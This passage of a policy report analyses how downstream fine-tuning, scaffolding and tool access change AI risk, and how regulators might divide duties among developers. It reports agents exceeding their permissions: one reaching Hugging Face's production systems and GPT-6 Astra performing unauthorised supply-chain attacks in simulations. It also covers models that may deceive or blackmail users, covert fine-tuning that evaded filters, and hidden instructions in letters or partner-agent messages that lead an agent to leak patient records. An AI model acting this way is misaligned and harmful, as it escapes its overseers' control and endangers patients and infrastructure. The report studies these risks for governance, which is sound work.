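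The extra reasoning training probably used less than 20% more compute, but that can still be a large amount of compute for a frontier model. The estimate shows what further training can add when a leading developer does it. Cedar, with a hundred thousand discharge letters, should expect a much smaller gain, although some downstream companies train on a larger scale, as Cursor did with the open model Kimi K2.5.

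Newer measurements of scaffolding's effects are plentiful and seem to contradict each other. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, excluding runs that a software fault disrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

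*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects similar cases from coding benchmarks ("harness" is another word for scaffold). On one benchmark, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Anthropic's own Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases to argue that scaffolds matter, so they do not show how large the effect typically is.

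Two other comparisons found almost no difference between scaffolds. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, judged by the time they would take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled the results for Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

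Much of the disagreement probably comes from the researchers' different starting points. The scaffolds in the METR and SWE-Bench comparisons all let the model take an action, see the result and try again. Once a model can do that, more elaborate software may add little. Gains tend to be larger when a scaffold supplies something that was missing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

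In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, that had been answering questions directly. All 57 runs improved on the small model's original score, and average accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points, to 76.3%. With the best scaffold, the small model outperformed a much larger model without one. The scaffolds worked best on problems that they could turn into fixed steps.

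Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard for agents, and they also warn that their results depend on which scaffold they used as the baseline. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for one benchmark reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The same change of scaffold sometimes helped one model and hurt another.

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a fuller scaffold gave an older Qwen model about 6 points over a minimal one, but gave a newer Qwen model only 2.67. In Starace's tests, the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Part of that gain may have come from the tools, since the simplest scaffold had a slightly different set. This hardly matters to a regulator, because a company like Dogwood chooses both the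 scaffold and the tools.

Average scores can also overstate added risk. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that tuning a scaffold could raise an agent's average score while making it worse at solving harder problems. Frontier risks are more likely to depend on those harder problems. If Dogwood's agent scores ten points higher on routine office work, that alone is weak evidence that it has become more dangerous.

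The risk a downstream provider adds through dangerous capabilities depends on how far it could push a model beyond what the upstream developer or a government tester has measured. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits each attempt at its cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and uses a simple scaffold (the software around the model), and it acknowledges that both choices lower the results. Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can manage. A company with a larger token budget and better software might therefore get better results from the same model than those AISI published.

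### More access, autonomy and users

A provider can add risk without changing the model's abilities or safeguards. Suppose Dogwood's agent at first only drafts orders for a doctor to approve. Dogwood then lets it place orders itself, gives it a password for the supplier's system and allows it to run overnight. The agent's mistakes, or a malicious instruction hidden in a scanned letter, can now have consequences before anyone sees them.

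Upstream test results may be of little help in establishing which downstream choices add risk. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of research and incident reports, points out that capability tests usually record whether an agent finished its task, but treat its tools, memory, network limits and permissions as background detail, even though these made the result possible. If Birch reported that its model can carry out an attack in a test, but not which permissions the model needed, Dogwood would not know which permissions to withhold.

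Dogwood would notice this kind of change more easily than a loss of safeguards, because somebody has to grant the access. It might still misjudge how dangerous the access is, especially after a change of model. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. If Dogwood replaced an older model with a newer one and kept the same permissions, those permissions could become more dangerous without any change showing in its settings.

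Adding users increases risk partly because rare failures happen more often when an agent is used more. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden instruction once in every 200,000 discharges. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would see this about once in ten years, and might never connect it with the agent. Across 500 such hospitals, it would happen about 50 times a year. If the hospitals reported these events to Dogwood, it could spot a pattern that no single hospital could.

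For frontier risks, a shared weakness may matter more than the number of separate accidents. An attacker who learned how to exploit that weakness could do so in all 500 hospitals on the same night. Harm that would have been small and scattered could then become one incident large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk.

More users also mean more people who might misuse the system. But if Birch already offers its model to millions of people, Dogwood's hospital staff add almost nothing to the number who could ask it for dangerous help. If Dogwood has removed a safeguard or added a dangerous capability, however, each new customer gains access to something Birch does not offer. Dogwood knows how many customers it has, though it may know much less about who uses the agent inside each hospital.

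### Harm traced to downstream changes

The experiments show that downstream choices can change what a system does. There is much less evidence that such a choice has caused serious harm in the real world. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues reported surprisingly few verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm. Their closest examples were deepfakes, which are not a frontier risk in the sense used here. Modified versions of the image model Stable Diffusion had made realistic fakes easier to produce, but nobody knew whether the fakes in the news came from modified models.

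More recent incidents have involved more capable agents. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI that an agent reached Hugging Face's production systems during a test of cyber abilities, while pursuing the test's goal. This appears to be the intrusion that Hugging Face called the first known case of its kind. AISI has also published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of AISI's routine cyber tests.

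Both incidents support the concern about access and autonomy, since the agents had the tools to act and their environments did not fully contain them. Commercial providers also connect agents to tools and networks, often with less security expertise than a government testing institute. But neither incident is a case of harm from a downstream provider's change, because the people running the agents were testing them, not selling a product built on someone else's model. Other incidents in 2026 may be such cases, so a regulator should search recent incident reports before relying on a finding from March 2025.

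Even a thorough search might find few cases, however often harm occurs. Williams and colleagues note that proving a modification caused a particular harm is difficult, and that journalists who report misuse tend not to ask whether anyone had modified the model. Very large harms are also rare, so a short record without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Few victims could arrange the comparison needed to prove the cause. If the discharge agent ordered the wrong drugs after reading a scanned letter that contained a hidden instruction, an investigator would want to give the same letter to Birch's original model and to Cedar's version. Each would run in a copy of Dogwood's product, with a harmless imitation of the ordering system. If the original model ignored the instruction and Cedar's version followed it, the fine-tuning would be a likely cause. If both followed it, the investigator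 would look next at the access Dogwood had given the agent. These tests require the letter, the settings and a working copy of each model, and Birch may have withdrawn the original by then.

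## Deciding between upstream, downstream and shared duties

After finding which choice adds a risk, a regulator must still decide who should have to deal with it. If Cedar's fine-tuning makes Birch's model refuse fewer dangerous requests, the regulator could require Cedar to test for this, Birch to check every fine-tuned model on its servers, or both. A duty on the wrong company costs money, prevents little, and can lead another company to do less than it did before.

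### Control, foresight, cost and means

Four questions help to place a duty:

- Who controls the feature that creates the risk?
- Who can foresee the risk?
- Who can prevent it most cheaply?
- Who has the money, skill and access to do so?

The question about cost comes from tort law. Around 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, recommend this as a starting point for dividing responsibility for AI, but show that it quickly leads to disagreement. In their example, an AI system gives plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the system could have added warnings, the platform that spread the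 answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest.

For unpredictable failures, such as made-up facts, Curl and Rozenshtein look to developers and the companies that build applications, since both can put protections around the system. For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the right target may be the user, who chose to cause harm. Penalizing users is weak protection against frontier risks, because a fine will not deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack, and that person may be anonymous or in another country. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary legal penalties need a defendant whom a court can identify and reach. When there is no such defendant, they see more value in controls on concentrated infrastructure such as chips and cloud computing, which in the hospital example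 means Alder.

The cost of a precaution has to be compared across the whole supply chain. Suppose 5,000 modifiers each spent $10,000 on testing refusals before and after fine-tuning, for a total of $50 million, while Birch could build one automatic test for $2 million and run it on every model its customers fine-tune. The duty would then belong with Birch, even though each modifier's own bill is small. If Birch had published the weights, it could not run its test on the copies, and the comparison would come out differently.

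The table applies the four questions to four risks.

| Risk | Who controls the feature | Who can foresee the risk | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who has the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed safeguards | Cedar, and Birch if Cedar trains on its servers | Birch in general; Cedar if it acts on purpose | Birch through an interface; Cedar with open weights | Birch; Cedar only sometimes |
| Added tools | Dogwood | Dogwood, with Birch's test results | Dogwood | Dogwood |
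| Dangerous customers | Whoever sells the access | The seller, if it checks | The seller | Birch and Alder; small sellers less so |
| Hidden faults from training | Birch | Birch, in part | Birch | Birch |

The case for upstream duties is clearest for hidden faults from training. Curl and Rozenshtein note that applications can inherit the weaknesses of the model beneath them, so one repair by Birch could protect every product built on its model. Cedar would have to look for the fault from outside the model.

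Responsibility for added tools is nearly as clear. Dogwood decides whether the agent can place an order, and it can easily withhold a permission. But Dogwood needs Birch's test results to judge which permissions are dangerous, so its duty to limit tools would work best if Birch also had a duty to share them. Whichever company makes the sale should check for dangerous customers.

The four questions have different answers for removed safeguards. Cedar makes the change, but Birch is more likely to know that such changes weaken refusals, and it has the staff to test for this. A shared duty makes sense while Cedar trains on Birch's servers. Once Cedar has downloaded the weights, only Cedar can test the modified model.

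Curl and Rozenshtein add that rules become blunter the further upstream they apply. Detailed knowledge of viruses can help people make vaccines or weapons, and a company that controls only the model's general abilities would have to restrict both uses. Dogwood, which sells only to hospitals, has a better idea of what its users need. Upstream duties therefore suit harms that a company can recognise without knowing who is asking or why, though few harms fit that description perfectly.

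### Three policies for downstream changes

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating downstream developers directly, making upstream developers guard against downstream changes, and relying on guidance and existing law. A government could combine them.

The best argument for regulating downstream is that the authority could act against the company that made the dangerous change. If Cedar sold a version of Birch's model that no longer refused anything, the authority could order Cedar to stop. With upstream rules alone, the authority would have to rely on Birch to act. The duties need not be heavy. Cedar might only have to update Birch's documentation, or show that its version stays within the limits of Birch's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

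Aviation already has a system of this kind. As Williams and colleagues explain, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. To get one, it must test whether the new part works and how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter rules, while a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. Aviation regulators can sort changes by their effect on things like weight, balance and structural strength. Nobody has an equally reliable way to tell which changes to an AI model are minor, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

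The main objection is that the authority would have to deal with far more companies, many of them poorly placed to comply. Williams and colleagues expect safety cases to get worse if many more companies have to write them, because there may be too few experts to prepare them and too few officials to read them properly. Some small firms might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules. Large fines would not solve this, because an authority watching thousands of modifiers would rarely inspect any one of them, and research on crime cited by Curl and Rozenshtein found that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Even a willing company might not have enough access to the model to find or repair a fault.

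Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a downstream developer only if two conditions hold. First, the developer has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is sufficiently likely to have done so. Second, a duty on that developer would meaningfully reduce the risk beyond what a duty on the upstream developer would achieve.

Under the upstream policy, Birch would have to consider before release how customers might change its model. It could fine-tune the model and build agents around it to see what becomes possible, then leave a margin in its safety case for improvements it had not tried. It could also forbid the most dangerous changes and watch for them. If a customer started fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, Birch would have to end that customer's access.

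This policy would let a few well-funded companies reduce the risk from thousands of customers, without the authority having to supervise those customers. Many upstream developers already say they do parts of this work, so the law would mostly hold them to it and bring the others up to the same standard. It could also require upstream developers to give their customers clearer instructions. In the United States, the maker of a food additive must label it with directions that keep food producers within safe limits. Birch could similarly state how far a customer can modify its model before Birch's safety tests no longer apply.

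The objection is that Birch cannot predict every change, or even see every change made on its own servers. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface so that it would act on harmful instructions. Their method evaded inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. If Birch released its model's weights openly, it would have no customer accounts to monitor.

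Fear of penalties could make Birch too restrictive and lead it to store customers' conversations for long periods. If the law covered only upstream developers, Birch could set up a subsidiary to train on data that Birch itself was not allowed to use. Lawmakers could close that gap by holding responsible whichever company has economic control over the work.

Relying on guidance and existing law would keep the regulated group as small as it is now. A government could advise modifiers to report incidents and to reassess a model if they suspect their changes have made it more dangerous, and advise upstream developers to warn customers whose changes appear to have increased the danger. Guidance needs no new legislation, and it lets a government try out a requirement before making it compulsory. But companies have little reason to follow advice that costs them money, and someone preparing an attack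 has no reason to follow it at all. Tort law can encourage companies to take care, but it imposes liability only after harm has occurred.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance in any case and include downstream changes in any regulation of upstream developers. Governments should then monitor harm from modified models and be ready to add duties for a small group of downstream developers. This order is sensible for most products, given how few harms anyone has traced to a downstream change. It is riskier for mass-casualty weapons, because the first clear case could be a disaster. For risks of that size, failed safety tests and near misses should also count as evidence.

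### Rules at the point of use

Some would regulate how people use a model instead of placing special duties on companies for training or changing it. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that liability for the makers of general-purpose tools would mean that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. Howard wanted lawmakers to focus on high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault (2025) makes a similar case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Perault observes that no single law governs how companies build computers, but the law punishes people who use them to commit crimes.

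The British government has taken a similar position. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes Baroness Lloyd of Effra describing AI as regulated "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". Under this approach, health regulators would set the rules for the discharge agent, and these would apply mainly to Elm and Dogwood.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give three reasons why this approach is poorly suited to frontier risks. First, some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise while the developer trained the model. Users could seldom detect these properties, and the system might deceive or blackmail the users themselves. Second, lawmakers would have to identify the main risks of each use in advance, but general-purpose models may enable activities that nobody has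 thought of yet. Third, rules on use may be more burdensome than rules on developers because they cover many more people and activities.

Their example of that burden is HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators have proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen US states. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination. It would have required companies that develop, distribute or use AI to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. It counted anything that could have such an effect as a "decision", including small choices on the way to the final one.

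Ball and Ramakrishnan apply this to a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and so who has a chance to apply. Employment was a high-risk area under the bill, so the business might have had to write both documents just to post the advertisement. An employer who used a language model to help write the job description might have had to do the same. Some firms would probably have avoided AI rather than do this extra work.

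The example counts less against rules on use than it first appears to. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted companies that the US Small Business Administration classes as small, so larger employers would face the problem. The problem also comes from one very broad definition. A rule that a doctor must approve every drug order an AI agent places would be far narrower, and hospitals could follow it without studying how the model works.

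Supporters of rules at the point of use can also cite the information regulators have there. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that a regulator could set a maximum error rate for a medical diagnosis tool, then use real results to check that the rule was reducing harm. Agencies already have staff and legal powers for such work, though products that fit no agency's field could go unregulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified. They say such a rule could address some of the risks of a developer using its own model to make money on financial markets.

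Their argument about training is harder to answer. A hospital rule would not cover an anonymous user who asked Birch's model for help with a weapon, and Elm could not be expected to discover that the model had learned to deceive it. Ritchie would keep the British approach but add safety requirements for the most powerful models, including compulsory testing before release. This fits the four questions, because Elm and Dogwood would answer for how the hospital uses the agent and Birch for the model's own dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and apply frontier rules to companies above a certain size, for example those spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

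### How a duty on one company can weaken another's efforts

Companies may change how much they spend on safety when the law makes somebody else responsible. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their checks, knowing that the restaurants would have to inspect the food anyway.

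Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, set out the economic model behind this comparison. In its simplest version there is one upstream and one downstream company, here Birch and Cedar, and safety is a single number. The model has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for Birch, for Cedar or for both.
2. Birch and Cedar agree how to split the revenue. Birch will get a share δ, and Cedar the rest.
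3. Birch builds the AI model and brings it to a safety level b, at a cost of c₀b².
4. Cedar adapts it and raises safety to a final level f, at a cost of c₁(f − b)².
5. The product brings in revenue of rf, so a safer product earns more.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. The costs are squared because each further improvement in safety is harder than the last. The two profits are:

- Birch: δrf − c₀b²
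- Cedar: (1 − δ)rf − c₁(f − b)²

Without regulation, each company improves safety until the next small improvement would cost as much as it would earn. Birch stops at b = δr/2c₀, and Cedar then adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let r, c₀ and c₁ equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally throughout. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, and the product's final safety is 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires Cedar's product to reach 0.40 and requires nothing of Birch. The product already exceeds that level, so the rule looks harmless.

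But Birch can now skip safety work. Cedar has to raise the product's safety from 0 to 0.40 by itself, and will do so because a small profit is better than none. This leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule. Birch's income falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety, so its profit rises from about 0.188 to 0.200.

| Minimum safety level | Safety from Birch | Safety added by Cedar | Final safety | Birch's profit | Cedar's profit |
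|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Cedar 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Cedar 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Birch 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Birch 0.30, Cedar 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

With these numbers, a minimum for Cedar below 0.375 changes nothing, because Birch would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting back. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model there is always some weak minimum (one below the safety level the companies would have reached without a rule) that backfires if it applies only to the downstream company. This holds for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share.

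A stricter minimum cannot backfire in this sense. Setting Cedar's minimum at 0.60 raises safety, but Cedar does nearly all the work and makes no profit, while Birch earns much more than before. If only Birch faces a minimum, however, Cedar still adds 0.25, because its gain from each improvement does not depend on the safety level Birch reached.

Rules for both companies give the best result in the table. The product is as safe as under the strict rule for Cedar, and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. They could not have achieved this with a promise alone, since each would have saved money by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The effect is larger in the paper's own example, which uses the same costs. There, minimums of 0.5 for the upstream company and 1 for the downstream company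 double the product's safety and raise each company's profit by a third.

The paper also includes more complicated versions, in which companies choose both the product's performance and its safety. In one example with three downstream companies, setting a minimum safety level for those companies alone made two of the three products less safe.

Laufer stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Two of its assumptions fit frontier risks poorly. First, it treats safety as one quantity, so Cedar can replace whatever Birch leaves out. But Cedar cannot repair a fault hidden in the original training, so if Birch cut back on safety work at that stage, the loss could be worse than the model predicts. Second, the model assumes that safer products earn more. A hospital will pay for accurate letters, but probably not much for protecting strangers from a cyberattack. If customers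 pay little for a kind of safety, Birch has little voluntary work to withdraw, and a weak rule for Cedar would do less damage.

The EU and California already regulate companies like Birch, so a new duty on Cedar would not be the only law in force. But California mostly requires Birch to publish its own safety plan and follow it. If Cedar had to test for weakened refusals, Birch could write less about them in its next plan. A regulator can guard against this by giving Birch a duty that covers the same risk whenever it gives one to Cedar.

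### Agents built from several companies' parts

Shared duties are harder to design when a risk comes from the way several companies' products work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with one AI model that can act very capably on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but together they could pose a serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system of hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, but a law based on model size might cover none of the small ones.

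In their two-model example, one developer owns both models and can keep them apart, but that may not be true of a commercial agent. Dogwood's discharge agent might run on Birch's model, use another firm's web browser, and arrange blood tests with a laboratory's booking agent that runs on a rival developer's model. If the booking agent passes on a message containing a hidden instruction, the discharge agent could treat the instruction as a request from a trusted partner and use the browser to send patient records out of the hospital, even though every company had tested its own part.

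Nobody controls the whole interaction, and each company could have foreseen only part of it. The four questions still work if the regulator asks them about each part of the problem. Dogwood chose the components of its own product, so it can test them together and limit what they can do. The aviation rule is a useful model because it requires whoever changes an aircraft to show that the whole aircraft is still safe.

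Dogwood's tests will be out of date as soon as a supplier changes something. Birch could replace the model behind its interface overnight, and the browser company could add a feature. Only the supplier knows about its change in advance, and it can warn its customers with little effort. The suppliers would therefore have a duty to give notice of changes, and Dogwood would have a duty to retest the product.

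The link between the hospital's agent and the laboratory's is harder, because Dogwood may not have made it. If Elm connected the two, Elm could decide what the laboratory's agent may ask for. If the agents found each other over the internet, nobody decided to make that connection. The practical answer is to place duties on each side. Each agent's operator could be required to treat outside messages as untrusted, record them, and be able to cut the connection.

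Incident reports would help with combinations of systems that nobody had thought to test. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest requiring companies that offer AI applications to report serious failures to an agency, much as makers of self-driving cars must report crashes. They acknowledge that a reportable incident is hard to define for systems with so many uses. For agents, the definition would need to include strange behaviour between two systems even when neither had obviously failed. The hospital and the laboratory might each see only an odd message, while an agency with both reports could recognise an attack.

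It would be better to divide responsibility than to place it all on Dogwood. Dogwood would be responsible for testing and limiting the complete product, while each supplier would be responsible for its own part and for warning of changes. Making Dogwood responsible for everything would be simpler, since the authority would have one company to call, but Dogwood cannot inspect Birch's training or the laboratory's agent, and its suppliers might do less if they knew that Dogwood would take the blame.

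### Tests for deciding which providers to cover

Even a well-placed downstream duty should not apply to every downstream provider. The law needs a criterion that separates Cedar or Dogwood from a company whose chatbot recommends recipes. Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion would pass four tests:

- It tracks risk, so that the providers it covers are more dangerous than those it leaves out.
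- It is easy to measure, so that a provider and the authority can both tell whether the duty applies.
- It is hard to game, so that a provider cannot escape by making a change that leaves the danger as it was.
- It does not catch too many providers, so that harmless firms avoid the cost and the authority can concentrate on the rest.

A criterion for assigning duties should track risk, be easy to measure and be hard to evade, but meeting one of these requirements often means failing another. A duty on "any provider whose product is dangerous" would track risk perfectly, but nobody could apply it without first testing every product. It is much easier to measure whether an agent can open web pages, but that criterion would cover thousands of harmless products. If the law covered only products sold as "autonomous", companies would avoid the duty by removing the word from their advertisements.

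Williams and colleagues also distinguish specific criteria, such as a fixed amount of computing power, from general ones, such as whether a provider has reason to believe it has raised a risk to an unacceptable level. A general criterion stays closer to the purpose of the law and needs fewer updates as techniques change. But Cedar would be less certain whether the law covers it, and the criterion may discourage Cedar from finding out. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of the same problem upstream, where a law that applies only once a developer's model shows dangerous properties gives the developer a reason not to look for them.

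## Selecting providers by how much they changed the model

A regulator could place duties only on the companies that change a model the most. Nobody can measure the size of a change directly, so lawmakers use the computing power spent on it as a proxy. The EU already applies such a rule to those who modify models, researchers have proposed stricter versions, and California counts later training differently.

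### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. It does not specify when a company that modifies the model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

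Suppose Birch trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cedar would apply the rule like this:

1. It checks that Birch's model is general-purpose. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.
2. It works out whether Cedar or Birch is making the change. If Cedar fine-tunes through Birch's interface, the answer may depend on who controls the weights.
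3. It finds or estimates Birch's training compute and divides by three, which gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. If it cannot know or estimate that figure, it uses a substitute. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².
5. It compares the result with the compute it used for its own training.

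The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For Birch's model, the substitute threshold is only a fifth of the true one, so if Birch keeps its training compute secret, its customers may face a stricter rule.

The Commission chose a share of the original compute rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Training on Cedar's letters would take roughly ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, even if the change to the model were similar.

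Above the threshold, Cedar would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification. A company outside the EU would also need a representative there. If Birch's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that Cedar's version does too. Cedar would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's reason is that Birch could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

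The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. It expected few modifiers to cross the one-third threshold at first and said it might change its approach as technology and the market developed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

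Responsibility for a modification below the line is less clear. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly when the modifier releases the model under its own name. Yet the Act does not require Cedar to tell Birch what it changed, so Orrick advises companies like Birch to demand reports and audit rights in their contracts. That is harder for a company that publishes open weights, because too many licence conditions could make it lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

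### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 shows how the rule might apply to a large modification. Cursor launched this coding model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pressed Cursor to explain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports that Kimi employees discovered the connection by examining the model.

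Cursor confirmed the next day that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this too, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and added that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, also wrote that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), but Robinson's post, which Dataconomy reproduces, refers to all the compute.

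If the base accounts for one quarter of the total, Cursor's training accounts for three quarters. That is three times the base and nine times the one-third line. The exact share hardly matters, because Cursor would fall below the line only if the base accounted for more than three quarters.

Cursor might count its compute differently from the Commission. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. Cursor made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and lawyers could disagree about whether the compute spent on the attempts counts. But Cursor would have to exclude at least eight ninths of its own training compute to avoid crossing the one-third threshold.

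Robinson gave only a share, so checking the total against 10²⁵ FLOP requires estimating the base model's compute. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives most of the numbers. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then trained K2.5 from it on about 15 trillion more, plus about 0.7 trillion in a later stage.

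The usual approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token. The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters every time. For Kimi K2.5, the number to enter is the 32 billion in use:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Quantity | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
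| Composer 2 in total | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The total is more than twice 10²⁵. Cursor's own training may also exceed 10²⁵, but the result does not depend on this, because the Commission counts the compute behind inherited weights in a model's total. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's reinforcement learning, which would add to the base model's compute.

Other uncertainties could lower the total. If Moonshot's two figures of 15 trillion tokens described the same training, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too close to the threshold to be sure the model crossed it, since the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. Robinson also did not explain how Cursor measured its share. Cursor did some of its training in low-precision number formats, which let chips perform more operations per hour, and the Commission counts every operation equally. If Cursor measured its share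 in chip-hours, a quarter of the chip-hours might not be a quarter of the FLOP.

On these estimates, Moonshot's model is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk and Cursor's version is above it. Cursor would then have the heavier duties even though Moonshot might not. But this calculation relies on public statements and assumes that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. It doesn't establish Cursor's legal position.

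The Commission treats code as a kind of text, so Composer 2 meets the initial test. Models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, are an exception. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained the model only on code, and that it could not do a user's taxes or write poems. But Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that is mostly code and an agent that also searches the web, answers questions and writes plans. Composer 2 also began as a general model, and training on code may not have erased its other abilities.

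Testing Composer 2 on work unrelated to software would help settle the question. Without such tests, Cursor has a weaker case for the exception than the maker of a chess program does. The exception would also be poorly suited to frontier risk, because a model that is good only at software could still help with a cyberattack.

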